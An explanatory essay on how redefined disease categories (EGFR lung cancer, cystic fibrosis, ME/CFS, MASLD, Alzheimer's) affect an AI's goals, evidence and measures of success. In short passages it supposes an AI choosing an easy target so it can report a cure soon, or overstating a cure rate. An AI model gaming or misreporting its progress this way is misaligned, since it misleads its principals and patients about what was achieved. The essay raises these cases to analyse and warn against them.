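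An AI looking for such splits could easily find too many. If it compared a treatment's effect across 20 unrelated features that made no real difference, it should expect about one to pass the usual 5% test by chance. A possible example from IPASS is that gefitinib's advantage was larger in patients aged 65 or over (hazard ratio 0.58) than in younger ones (0.81), a difference that just passed that test. But gefitinib was better in both age groups, so the finding would not have changed anyone's treatment. The EGFR result was much stronger, had a plausible mechanism, and reversed the choice of drug.

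### Survival and later switching

Many patients care more about how long they will live than about when a scan first shows growth. Fukuoka, Wu and colleagues, in *Biomarker analyses and final overall survival results*, found no significant difference in survival between the two treatments after 954 of the 1,217 patients had died. The median survival figures below come from ecancer.

| Patients | Hazard ratio, progression or death | Hazard ratio, death | Median survival, gefitinib | Median survival, chemotherapy |
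|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 | 0.90 | 18.8 months | 17.4 months |
| With the mutation | 0.48 | 1.00 | 21.6 months | 21.9 months |
| Without the mutation | 2.85 | 1.18 | 11.2 months | 12.7 months |

Patients could change treatment once their tumours grew. Of those with the mutation who had started on chemotherapy, 64.3% later took gefitinib or a similar drug, so for most of these patients the trial compared taking such a drug first with taking it second. Gefitinib could have prolonged life in both groups, so equal survival doesn't show that the drug fails to do so. Equal survival suggests that the order matters little for survival if a patient eventually gets both treatments.

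That condition is often not met. About a third of the patients in IPASS had no further drug treatment, and Chih-Hsin James Yang, who presented the survival results, noted that many people in ordinary practice never get a second treatment either. The choice of first treatment also affects how patients feel. According to *Health related quality of life* (2011), patients with the mutation went a median of 15.6 months on gefitinib before their quality of life declined, compared with 3.0 months on chemotherapy. For patients without the mutation, the median was 1.4 months on either treatment.

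The evidence that gefitinib harmed patients without the mutation is therefore strong for tumour growth and weak for survival. The progression data showed that patients with and without the mutation needed opposite treatments, but an AI that looked only at deaths would have found no significant difference between the two groups.

Doctors now test for the mutation before they choose a treatment for advanced adenocarcinoma. In 2025 and 2026, patients with the common EGFR mutations usually start on either osimertinib, a newer drug of the same type, with or without chemotherapy, or amivantamab with lazertinib. Most patients without such a mutation get immunotherapy, often with chemotherapy, unless their tumour has another mutation that a drug can target.

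An AI told to treat this cancer needs to run the test and give each patient the drug that suits them. It does not have to trade one part off against the other.

### The people whom cystic fibrosis drugs don't help

Cystic fibrosis is a harder case because no drug corrects the underlying fault in one group of patients. Mutations in the CFTR gene disable a channel that carries chloride in and out of cells. Mucus in the lungs then becomes too thick to clear, and bacteria settle in it and gradually destroy the lungs. Most patients make the CFTR protein, but in a faulty form that drugs called modulators can partly repair.

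*Trying to Cure My Cystic Fibrosis* (Witten, 2026) recounts how these drugs reached more patients. The first, ivacaftor, worked for one mutation, which about 5% of patients have. Trikafta, approved in 2019, combines ivacaftor with two other drugs and raised the share of patients the modulators could treat to about 90%. In April 2026 American regulators extended Trikafta and a newer combination to anyone whose mutation produces some CFTR protein. This made about 800 more people eligible, according to the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *FDA Approves Expansion of Two CFTR Modulator Therapies* (2026), and about 95% of American patients are now eligible, according to the trade magazine RT.

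Most of the rest make essentially no CFTR protein, so a modulator has nothing to repair. Witten is one of them and researches gene therapy.

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity founded in 1955, helped pay for the development of modulators. Its mission, according to its *About Us* page, is "to cure cystic fibrosis" and to give all people with the disease the chance of a long, fulfilling life. After Trikafta's approval, someone could have argued that the first aim was nearly achieved. Michael Boyle, soon to become the Foundation's chief executive, acknowledged in BioCentury's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation to invest $500M to support development of therapies* (2019) that it might be easy to think little unmet need remained.

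The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation (2019) restated its aim within days of the approval. It announced a programme called Path to a Cure, with $500 million to spend through 2025, to find treatments for the underlying cause and "a cure for every person" with the disease. It planned to repair faulty protein, restore protein where patients make none, and correct or replace the gene. The new wording is more useful to anyone who has to act on it, because someone who has helped only most patients can hardly claim to have met it, though they might claim to have cured "cystic fibrosis".

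From 2020 to 2024 the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation invested in 31 drug development programmes run by companies (Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, *Our 2020–2024 Long-term Strategic Plan*, 2025). In 2025 it committed up to $24 million more to editing G542X, a common mutation that stops patients from making the CFTR protein (Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, *Research and care update*, 2025). By September of that year it had promised up to $33 million to the company ReCode (MedNous, *ReCode tightens focus*). ReCode's main project is an inhaled treatment that carries the genetic instructions for making CFTR into lung cells.

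The aim has changed little since. In the plan it released in January, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation (2026) seeks "a genetic cure for all people with CF" and better care for people living with the disease now. The Foundation expects to spend $1.5 billion on research and care over five years. In *Milestones III Raises More Than $250M to Advance a Cure* (2026), it warns that one genetic therapy could cost up to ten times as much to develop as a new therapy did a decade ago.

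No such therapy has reached patients yet. ReCode expected results from its mid-stage trial by the end of 2026, according to *Phase 2a trial testing mRNA therapy in cystic fibrosis fully enrolled* (Inácio, 2026). In a late November podcast interview, *Social Needs, Access Gaps Remain in Cystic Fibrosis Despite Modulators*, Milla (2026) says the most pressing need is treatment for the 5% to 10% of patients who are not eligible for modulators.

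The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation hasn't put all its effort into people who don't benefit from modulators. Its *2024 Annual Report* describes them as the priority for genetic therapies, but it also lists up to $6.6 million more for Sionna, a company developing another modulator. In August 2026, a Sionna drug failed to add any meaningful benefit to Trikafta (Gardner, 2026, *Sionna cystic fibrosis drug fails key trial, removing threat to Vertex*). The investment may still have been reasonable, since some patients have side effects on the existing drugs and need an alternative.

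Asking patients doesn't settle the balance either. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *A Deeper Dive* describes a survey that drew almost 2,000 responses from patients, families, clinicians and others. In it, 97% thought it very important or essential to fund research towards a cure, and 96% thought the same of research into complications. Almost everyone wanted both, so a funder who can't fully pay for both learns little from these answers. An AI that consults its principal should ask about trade-offs, such as whether to delay a treatment for digestive problems by two years to speed up a gene therapy by one.

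### Four ways to divide the effort

Suppose a disease has split into three parts and an AI directs twelve research teams. Each team adds a fixed amount to the chance of curing the part it works on.

| Part | Patients | Years each gains from a cure | Chance of a cure added per team | Expected years gained per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 5 | 5 percentage points | 1,500 |
| B | 1,000 | 4 | 8 percentage points | 320 |
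| C | 500 | 30 | 2 percentage points | 300 |

The last column multiplies the three before it. For part A, 6,000 × 5 × 0.05 = 1,500. Four plausible rules then give four different plans:

| Rule | Teams on A, B and C | Chance of curing A, B and C | Expected years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total benefit | 12, 0, 0 | 60%, 0%, 0% | 18,000 |
| Easiest first | 0, 12, 0 | 0%, 96%, 0% | 3,840 |
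| Worst-off first | 0, 0, 12 | 0%, 0%, 24% | 3,600 |
| Equal shares | 4, 4, 4 | 20%, 32%, 8% | 8,480 |

The argument for the largest total is that a year of life matters equally whoever gets it. But under this rule, people in part C, who stand to lose 30 years each, get no help while part A remains uncured. Worst-off first gives them priority, but patients in part A forgo 18,000 expected years so that part C can gain 3,600, and there is a 76% chance that nobody benefits.

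A middle position, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the priority view, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. An AI could apply it by giving extra weight to each year gained in part C. A team working on part A gains five times as many years, so part C would come first only if that weight exceeded five. The principal can at least say whether a weight of five seems too high.

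The easiest-first rule does poorly in the table, which leaves out what researchers learn along the way. Ivacaftor helped only about one patient in twenty, but it later became an ingredient of the combination that helped most patients. Starting with a small, tractable part did much less for people who make no CFTR protein, whose treatment needs a different technology. An AI might also favor the rule for the wrong reason, because if it wanted to report a cure soon, it would choose part B whatever the patients needed.

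Giving each part an equal share seems fair, and it avoids the risk of putting every team on one part. But the shares depend on how doctors have drawn the categories. If they divided part A into two subtypes, there would be four parts with three teams each, and A's patients would have six teams instead of four without any change in their illness. Dividing the teams by number of patients avoids this, but then part C gets less than one team.

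All four rules assume that each team works on a single part. If teams could instead work on a treatment for all three parts, and each team added 2 percentage points to its chance of success, one team would gain 980 expected years. With all twelve teams on it, everyone would have a 24% chance of a cure, and the expected gain would be 11,760 years. Part C would do as well as under worst-off first, and parts A and B would do far better. Some genetic therapies that the Foundation supports are of this kind, since a working copy of the CFTR gene could in principle help patients with any mutation. An AI should look for such a treatment before it decides whom to put first.

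The arithmetic also depends on the twelfth team adding as much as the first. Later teams usually add less because the first ones take the best ideas, so even an AI that cared only about the total would move some teams from A to B and C.

### Partial success

An AI that has cured one part of a disease has made progress on the goal of curing the disease, because the goal covered those patients from the start and they are no longer ill. In cystic fibrosis, the predicted median survival rose from 46 years in 2015–2019 to 65 in 2020–2024, according to the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *2024 Patient Registry Highlights*. That is clearly progress, even though some patients still have no modulator.

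An AI that gave no value to partial success would also choose badly. It would prefer a plan with a 1% chance of curing everyone and a 99% chance of curing no one to a plan that was certain to cure 90% of patients.

The argument against declaring success at that point is that an AI stops working on a goal once it marks it as achieved, and donors and companies may lose interest too. The remaining patients are then worse off than before, because they are few and their disease is harder to treat. Trials of new treatments also struggle to find enough people who don't take modulators, which is partly why the Foundation pays for a study of them.

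A good overall figure can hide these patients, as the average did in IPASS. The registry listed 2,387 people as ineligible for modulators in 2024 because of their age or mutations. Their median survival may be more than a decade shorter than the overall median of 65 years. Witten describes frustration at the "triumphalist narrative" about the disease. A separate charity, Emily's Entourage, works for what it calls the "final 10%" (*Genetic Therapies for the Final 10%*, 2025).

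Even the patients who do well on modulators haven't been cured, so an AI that reported "cystic fibrosis cured in 95% of patients" would be wrong. Milla points out that these patients depend on a continuous supply of the drugs, and that some have struggled to keep their insurance.

These two arguments are compatible. Progress comes in degrees, so an AI can report how many people it has helped and still say that the goal is unmet. The harder decision is whether to keep going when very few patients remain and each further cure is very expensive. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation can afford to continue because it has reserves of about eleven times its 2025 operating budget, according to one of its fundraising pages. A poorer charity might reasonably stop and spend its money on another disease. It should then tell its donors and the remaining patients that it stopped before meeting its goal.

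## Whether evidence from the old category still applies

An AI that has settled which patients its goal covers still has to decide which treatments to trust. Most of what doctors know about a disease comes from studies that enrolled patients under an earlier definition. Discarding those studies whenever a definition changed would often leave the AI with almost no evidence, but relying on all of them could lead it to give patients a treatment that had only helped people who would now get a different diagnosis.

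### When a result carries over

An effect modifier is a characteristic that makes a treatment work better or worse, as the EGFR mutation did for gefitinib in the IPASS trial. An old result applies to a new group of patients only if the study included patients like them and the effect modifiers are about as common in the new group as they were in the study.

If a modifier has become more or less common, researchers can sometimes correct for that:

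effect in the new group = Σ P(m | new group) × effect(m), summed over the values m of the modifier

Suppose an exercise programme adds 10 points on a 100-point scale of physical function for patients who recover normally after exertion, and 2 points for patients whom exertion makes worse. (The numbers are invented.) In a trial where 70% of patients recover normally, the average gain is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points

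Doctors then redefine the disease so that only patients who get worse after exertion have it. The trial was sound, but the average gain among these patients is 2 points. The AI can calculate this figure from the trial data if the researchers recorded which patients got worse after exertion; otherwise it has only the overall average of 7.6. If the trial had enrolled no such patients, no calculation could recover the effect in them.

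Evidence can carry over even to a very different group of patients if the treatment works equally well in everyone. But nobody has a complete list of effect modifiers. The reason for the redefinition is a sensible place to start looking for them, because a feature that doctors think marks out a different illness may well change how patients respond.

### Chronic fatigue syndrome

Myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS) has no established blood test, so studies rely on written criteria, and by 2015 researchers had produced at least nine sets. The loosest, the Oxford definition of 1991, requires only six months of unexplained fatigue that impairs the patient physically and mentally. The 1994 definition from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also requires four symptoms from a list of eight. One of the eight is post-exertional malaise, a worsening after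 physical or mental effort that can last for days. In 2015 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine made that symptom compulsory.

A person with unexplained fatigue and no post-exertional malaise therefore has the disease under the Oxford definition but not under the newest one. This matters a lot for graded exercise therapy (GET), in which patients raise their activity in planned steps, because more exertion may well have a different effect on people whom exertion makes ill. The other disputed treatment is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy intended to change thoughts and habits that may prolong the illness.

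*Diagnosis and Treatment of Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* (Smith, Nelson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed both treatments for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). It pooled trials that had used different definitions of the illness and found some benefit from each treatment. After patients' groups objected, the reviewers published an addendum in July 2016 that reanalyzed the evidence without the trials that used the Oxford definition. They separated these trials because the Oxford definition can include people who have another fatiguing illness or who would have recovered anyway.

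The four GET trials had 656 patients in total. Three of them had used the Oxford definition, including PACE, a large British trial published in 2011. Removing those three left one trial of 49 patients. The reviewers also removed two of the seven CBT trials, PACE and a 1996 trial of 60 patients. The table gives the reviewers' strength-of-evidence ratings, which express confidence in a conclusion, not the size of a benefit.

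| Outcome | GET, all trials | GET, without Oxford trials | CBT, all trials | CBT, without Oxford trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical function | Moderate | Insufficient | Low | Insufficient |
| Fatigue | Low | Insufficient | Low | Low |
| Quality of life | Insufficient (no trials) | Insufficient (no trials) | Low, for no benefit | Low, for no benefit |
| Employment | Low | Insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient |
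| Overall improvement | Moderate | Insufficient | Low | Insufficient |

At least one downgrade had a cause other than the definition. The 2014 report had combined CBT with other kinds of counselling, and separating them lowered the rating for overall improvement from moderate to low before the reviewers removed any trial.

The one remaining GET trial found that patients improved in function, fatigue and overall, as the Oxford trials had. The rating fell to "insufficient" because 49 patients are too few to rely on, not because the trial found no benefit. For CBT and physical function, removing the Oxford trial barely changed the estimate. Across the four trials that used the same 100-point scale, CBT's average advantage was 10.5 points with the Oxford trial and 9.2 without it. Both estimates were very imprecise, with confidence intervals from below −7 to above 27, so neither establishes a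 benefit. Leaving out a different trial, whose result was far from the others, changed the estimate more, to 6.0 points with an interval wholly above zero.

The only evidence in the addendum that CBT has no benefit concerns quality of life, which did not improve in two of three trials. None of the three used the Oxford definition. Removing Oxford trials could also weaken a negative conclusion. There was low-strength evidence that other forms of counselling do not improve function, but without the Oxford trials the evidence was insufficient to conclude either way.

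Patient advocates drew stronger conclusions than the addendum supports. *US Federal agency downgrades its advice on CBT and GET* (Spotila, 2016) put the findings under the heading "GET is Ineffective for ME Patients", and a version by Dimmock and Spotila, *AHRQ Agrees* (2016), called GET "useless". Spotila argues more convincingly that doctors should not recommend a treatment on the basis that it helped people who may not have had the disease, especially when patients report in surveys that it harmed them. A doctor can reasonably stop recommending a treatment without proof that it fails. Most of the trials reported harms poorly, so they provide little evidence about whether GET is harmful.

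The addendum also did not include a test of the treatments in the newest category, because the remaining trials had mostly used criteria that did not require post-exertional malaise. Smith and colleagues described trials in patients who meet definitions of ME or ME/CFS as "blatantly missing".

The PACE investigators partly anticipated the objection. In their 2011 report, they separately analysed the 427 of their 641 participants who also met an international version of the CDC criteria, and the 329 who met criteria for ME that included fatigue after exertion. Results in both groups were similar to those in the whole trial. This is the right kind of check because it tests, within the trial, whether the feature suspected of changing the treatments' effects does so. It isn't conclusive, since fatigue after exertion is a looser requirement than post-exertional malaise as later definitions describe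 it. Participants also knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own fatigue, which could bias the results in any subgroup.

*Management of Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome (ME/CFS)* (Chou, McDonagh and colleagues, 2022) updated the American review for the CDC with 66 treatment trials, half of them new. It found small to moderate average benefits from exercise and CBT, but the strength of evidence was low. Results were similar when the reviewers grouped trials by definition, and the differences were not statistically significant. But each group contained few trials, and few trials had required post-exertional malaise, so the reviewers considered it uncertain whether the findings apply to patients who have it. Treating the lack of a significant difference as proof that the definition doesn't matter would be the advocates' mistake in reverse. According to CDC's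 *Summary of Public Comments and PNW EPC response*, 135 people and organisations commented on the draft, and the reviewers responded by making the limits of the research clearer.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) took a stricter position in its October 2021 guideline, which makes post-exertional malaise necessary for a diagnosis. Its committee put less trust in trials that had not required this symptom. NICE tells doctors not to offer exercise programmes with fixed increases in activity, including GET. It allows CBT for managing symptoms but not as a cure. Peter White, who had led PACE, and a large group of colleagues replied in 2023 that NICE had weakened the trial evidence by adopting a new definition. They also objected that NICE had preferred surveys to trials as evidence of harm, and that therapists in the trials had agreed each increase with the patient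 instead of imposing it.

Much of this dispute is about what to do when nobody has studied the right patients. White and his colleagues would keep the old results until someone shows that the new group responds differently, while NICE wanted evidence from the new group first. NICE's caution seems justified for GET, because exertion is both the treatment and what makes these patients worse. It is less clearly justified for CBT, which carries no comparable risk. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, gave up updating its review of exercise therapy in December 2024, partly because there was too little new research, and NICE's advice still stood in 2025. An AI working on ME/CFS should therefore record GET as unproven in patients with post-exertional malaise, with a plausible mechanism of harm, and not as a treatment that trials have shown to fail.

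### Fatty liver disease

Liver specialists faced the same question in 2023, when metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease (MASLD) replaced non-alcoholic fatty liver disease (NAFLD). Doctors diagnosed NAFLD by exclusion. According to *MetALD*, a review of the new names, the diagnosis required fat in at least 5% of liver cells, no other evident cause, and an alcohol intake below 30 grams a day for men or 20 for women. MASLD instead requires a fatty liver and at least one risk factor, such as obesity or raised blood sugar.

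European specialists decided to apply all the NAFLD evidence to MASLD. The *EASL–EASD–EASO Clinical Practice Guidelines* justify this mainly by the overlap between the two groups of patients. In a large group of NAFLD patients from a specialist clinic, 99.8% of diagnoses agreed with the new definition. In an American population survey, 5.3% of people with NAFLD did not meet the new criteria. Patients' characteristics were almost identical under the two definitions, non-invasive tests were equally accurate at the same cut-offs, and death rates were similar.

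Other comparisons agree. To address the worry about old evidence, Younossi, Paik and colleagues (2024) compared the old and new categories and reached the conclusion in their title, *Clinical profiles and mortality rates are similar*. HMP Global Learning Network's *NAFLD or MASLD?* reports that about 99% of patients in TARGET-NASH, an American registry, met the new criteria. That study covered 5,745 adults at 65 centres. One of its investigators, quoted in Pharmaceutical Technology's *Study finds most patients in TARGET-NASH registry meet revised MASLD criteria*, assured colleagues that the change would not disrupt research already under way.

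With an overlap this large, excluding the patients who no longer qualify can hardly change a trial's average effect. If they make up 1% of participants, and the treatment raised their recovery rate by 50 percentage points less than everyone else's, excluding them raises the average effect by only half a percentage point.

But most of these figures show how many people with the old diagnosis qualify for the new one. To judge whether old studies represent the new group, we need to know how many people with the new diagnosis would have qualified for the old one. *Prognostic value of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* provides the counts for 2,289 patients who had scans of their heart arteries. Of these, 368 had NAFLD, 415 had MASLD and 359 had both. So 98% of the old group qualified for the new diagnosis, but only 87% of the new group qualified for the old one. The other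 56 patients with MASLD would not have met the entry criteria of a NAFLD trial. The patients in this study were 68 on average and at risk of heart disease, so the proportion excluded may be lower elsewhere. The two groups were also alike in most respects, which makes a very different response to treatment less likely.

The European specialists warn that their recommendations may not apply to MetALD, the new category for patients who have metabolic risk factors and also drink more than the MASLD limit. NAFLD studies had excluded such drinkers, and alcohol itself damages the liver, so both conditions are in doubt for these patients.

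A few researchers are more cautious about MASLD itself. *Nutritional Interventions Targeting the Gut Microbiome in MASLD* points out that most trials of treatments aimed at gut bacteria predate both the new definition and the current emphasis on recording patients' metabolic features and liver scarring. The second problem seems more serious, because a trial that didn't record scarring would be hard to apply to a particular patient even if the disease had kept its name.

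A search can miss evidence that still applies if it was published under the old name. An AI that searched only for "MASLD" would miss almost everything published before 2023. *What's in a name?*, an article on the renaming of polycystic ovary syndrome to PMOS, lists broken search terms and uncertain comparisons between old and new patient groups among the problems liver researchers had, and predicts similar problems with PMOS. Keeping the old names as search terms and checking each study's entry criteria would fix the search problem.

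### Differences hidden inside a label

An AI system's training data is also evidence from an old category. In *AI-driven diagnostic and prognostic models for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*, Sujana and Vivekananda (2026) review 73 studies and warn that most current models were trained on NAFLD labels. These models may make more mistakes in hospitals that use the MASLD definition. Given the overlap between the two definitions, the risk is probably small for most patients and greater for those who qualify only under the new one.

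A label whose definition hasn't changed can also mislead if it covers groups nobody has told apart. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, named this problem hidden stratification. Their best-known example is the pneumothorax program that had learned to recognise chest drains. Its developers had trained it on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, in which every collapsed lung had the same label.

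A radiologist on the team reviewed the program's mistakes and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The team then recorded whether each pneumothorax case in the test set had a drain. They measured performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

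| Test cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All pneumothoraces | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

Drains were present in 80% of the cases, so the overall score of 0.87 mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. It did not show that the program was much less reliable for untreated patients, whose lives may depend on a diagnosis.

The same paper describes a milder example, a program that detected 98.1% of all hip fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. It missed more of the subtle fractures because they were rarer and harder to see, not because of a misleading clue like the drain.

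These programs are old, and newer ones may well do better on both tasks, but an AI told to cure a disease can make the same kind of error with any evidence that groups several conditions under one label. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest three ways to look for hidden groups. Experts can list the likely subtypes in advance and label them, though this misses any subtype they haven't thought of. They can also study the program's errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did. Finally, a computer can sort the cases into clusters by how the program represents them internally. Clustering worked fairly well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the cases in a high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, it barely separated the known subtypes.

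Recent work suggests why clustering can fail. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that training tends to make a network ignore differences that don't help it predict the label. A difference in how a hospital took the images may therefore be missing from the network's internal representation, even though it affects the results. Hospital records often don't supply the missing information. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which a program fails don't always match the information that developers have about patients. For a disease that hasn't yet split, the relevant information may not exist, because nobody has had a reason to collect it.

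### Models that still use the old categories

Language models often give an outdated answer even when they have learned that a category has changed. Vladika and colleagues tested models on questions where the medical consensus had changed, and 32% to 41% of answers, depending on the model, matched the superseded conclusion. The training data for one model, OLMo 2, is public, so the researchers could count how often the relevant reviews appeared in it. Older reviews appeared more often than newer ones, presumably because other writers had had longer to cite them. A newly redefined disease has the same problem, because for years more text will use the old definition than the new one.

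Guan and colleagues found a similar pattern with clinical guidelines. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation in 71% of cases and the superseded one in 15%. Models' accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, instead of dropping at the date their training data ended. An AI therefore can't assume it knows about every change before that date.

Giving a model the new guideline helps, but doesn't guarantee that the model will fully apply it. When a guideline replaced one recommendation with another, the small model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely recognised the change in 94.5% of cases but applied it fully in only 41.1%.

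Disease codes give a more exact test, because a code is either in the current list or not. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were asked to assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary for medical records, to 68 hospital discharge summaries. Without a list to consult, the models gave codes that were not in the current American edition 11% to 19% of the time. Some of these codes were retired, some belonged to another country's edition, and some had never existed.

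When the models had to choose from five candidates retrieved from the current list, nonexistent codes almost disappeared, but accuracy also fell. The models' F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's codes that are right with the share of the correct codes it finds, dropped from 44–61% to 19–23%. The researchers' company sells a competing system and had used it to produce some of the reference answers, which is a reason for some caution about the F1 scores. The count of nonexistent codes does not depend on those answers. An up-to-date list can stop an AI from using a retired category, but the AI may still put the patient in the wrong current one.

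Old labels can also be useful. In *Bridging the Version Gap*, Liu and Nguyen (2026) trained a model to assign codes from ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, and added hospital records coded under the ninth revision to its training data. The older records raised the model's F1 on some 18,000 rare codes from 8.4% to 10.7%, even though fewer than a quarter of the old codes have an exact match in the new revision. The model read the written description of each code, which probably let it learn from related diseases even when the codes differed. Its accuracy on rare codes is still very low, and all the records came from one American institution.

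An AI that monitors patient records must also notice when a category has changed. If a clinic adopts the newer test for gestational diabetes, diagnoses may triple within a month, which could look like an epidemic. According to *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026), existing monitoring tools detect such shifts but don't distinguish a change in what a code means from a change in the patients. The paper proposes software meant to tell them apart and demonstrates it on artificial data. It also warns that the software will sometimes be wrong and that people should review its alerts. Recording which definition applied to each diagnosis would make the task much easier.

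The tests developers use to check a model can depend on old categories. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* describes a small model that its developers retrained on current cancer guidelines. Its score rose from 44.8% to 58.4% on lung cancer questions marked by current standards, but fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on an older set whose answer key was largely out of date. A developer with only the older test would have concluded that the retraining had made the model worse.

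## Measuring success when the category moves

An outdated test can make an improved system look worse. Even after a sound goal translation, an AI's results can also improve only because patients have changed category, without any of them being healthier. This second error is harder to catch, because a principal has little reason to question better figures.

### Averages that rise when patients change group

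The American humorist Will Rogers supposedly joked that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. Moving a patient from one group to another can likewise raise the average survival of both groups. Suppose doctors sort six patients with a disease into a mild group and a severe group. A new scan then shows disease that the old scan missed in one patient in the mild group, who will live six years, so the doctors move this patient to the severe group.

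| | Mild group: years each patient lives | Mean | Severe group: years each patient lives | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new scan | 10, 9, 6 | 8.3 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 |
| After the new scan | 10, 9 | 9.5 | 6, 3, 2, 1 | 3 |

Both averages rise, but everyone lives as long as before, and the mean for all six stays at 5.2 years. This happens whenever the patient who moves is below the old group's average and above the new group's. Better diagnosis tends to move such patients, because someone whose disease shows up only on a new scan is usually sicker than the rest of the mild group but less sick than people whose disease was already obvious.

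Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985), in *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*, found this effect in lung cancer. They compared patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher for the 1977 patients in each of the three main stages. But the 1977 patients had newer scans, which revealed small metastases (tumours that have spread) that earlier doctors would have missed. When Feinstein and his colleagues staged patients by symptoms, which scans don't alter, survival was similar in the two periods.

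Combining the stages would have removed only part of the illusion. *The Will Rogers phenomenon* reports that survival was also higher in the 1977 group as a whole, and describes a "zero-time shift" in that group's favour. If doctors find a cancer earlier in its course, they start counting survival earlier. A patient who dies in June has survived five months if diagnosed in January, but eight months if diagnosed the previous October, even if treatment made no difference.

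Grading standards can drift without any new technology. Pathologists give prostate cancers a Gleason score according to how abnormal the tissue looks, and a higher score means a worse outlook. Studies suggested that low-grade prostate cancer had become rarer since the early 1990s, and the urologist Peter Albertsen suspected that pathologists had changed how they scored it. His team collected biopsies from 1,858 men diagnosed between 1990 and 1992, and a specialist rescored the biopsies between 2002 and 2004.

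The mean score rose from 5.95 to 6.8. *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, a review of evidence on these tumours, reports that the specialist gave a higher score to 171 of the 454 biopsies that had originally scored 6. Albertsen's team then calculated a grade-adjusted death rate from prostate cancer by finding the rate at each score and averaging those rates for a fixed mix of scores. It was 2.08 deaths per 100 men per year with the old scores and 1.50 with the new ones. The apparent 28% improvement came entirely from the rescoring, because both figures describe the same men and the same deaths.

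In Urology Times' *decade long gleason shift may influence study conclusions*, Albertsen advises anyone comparing new patients with earlier ones to have the old slides read again, "because the yardstick has changed". An AI that adopts a better test halfway through a project likewise needs to reclassify its early patients with that test. Otherwise it could report progress in every part of a split disease when it had only sorted the patients more accurately.

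### Two definitions of Alzheimer's disease

A definition can also affect whether treatment appears to have worked. *Biomarkers, diagnosis, and the meaning of disease* (Terman, 2026) describes how doctors recognised Alzheimer's disease by its symptoms for much of the twentieth century. They can now detect the two proteins involved, amyloid and tau, in living patients. These proteins start to build up more than a decade before a person's thinking is clearly impaired, and specialists disagree about whether someone in that period already has the disease.

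*Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) presents the work of a group convened by the Alzheimer's Association, an American charity. The paper defines the disease by biomarkers, which are measurable signs of what is happening in the body. One abnormal result on an early biomarker is enough for a diagnosis, even if the patient has no symptoms. The result can come from a brain scan for amyloid, certain tests of spinal fluid, or a blood test with at least 90% accuracy.

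The International Working Group, a panel of dementia specialists, replied the same year in *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct* (Dubois, Villain and colleagues, 2024). The group requires both abnormal biomarkers and measurable problems with memory or thinking for a diagnosis. It describes most healthy people with amyloid as "at risk" and reserves "presymptomatic" for the few who are almost certain to develop symptoms, such as people with some inherited mutations.

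| Person | Alzheimer's Association | International Working Group |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired thinking, abnormal biomarkers | Alzheimer's disease | Alzheimer's disease |
| Normal thinking, amyloid only | Alzheimer's disease | At risk |
| Normal thinking, amyloid and widespread tau | Alzheimer's disease | Presymptomatic Alzheimer's disease |
| Impaired thinking, normal biomarkers | Another cause | Another cause |

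Jack and colleagues compare early Alzheimer's disease to a slow-growing cancer, which exists before the patient feels it. Many people with amyloid die without symptoms, but Jack and colleagues think this is because something else kills them first. As evidence, they cite people with Down syndrome, who produce too much amyloid. By one estimate, 95% of people with Down syndrome develop dementia in their lifetime, typically from their mid-fifties, when few people die of other causes.

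Dubois and colleagues accept the cancer comparison for people with Down syndrome or the inherited mutations, but not for anyone else. They cite an estimate that a 65-year-old man with amyloid has a 21.9% lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia, about 1.7 times the risk of a man without it. They would rather compare amyloid to high cholesterol, which doctors treat to prevent heart attacks but don't call a heart attack. *Disentangling risk of progression and clinical trajectories in preclinical AD* (Villain, 2025) puts the risk of progression for people with amyloid alone at 5% to 31%.

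The two groups largely agree on the facts but disagree about the level of risk at which the disease begins. Sperling (2026), in *Alzheimer's Disease Begins Years Before Symptoms*, defends the Association's definition but accepts that some people with abnormal biomarkers will never decline. Jack and colleagues cite an analysis that compared healthy people with those who had neither amyloid nor tau. People with amyloid alone progressed to dementia at 1.5 times the rate of that comparison group, and people who also had tau in the brain's outer layer progressed at about 40 times the comparison group's rate. Both groups advise against testing healthy people outside research.

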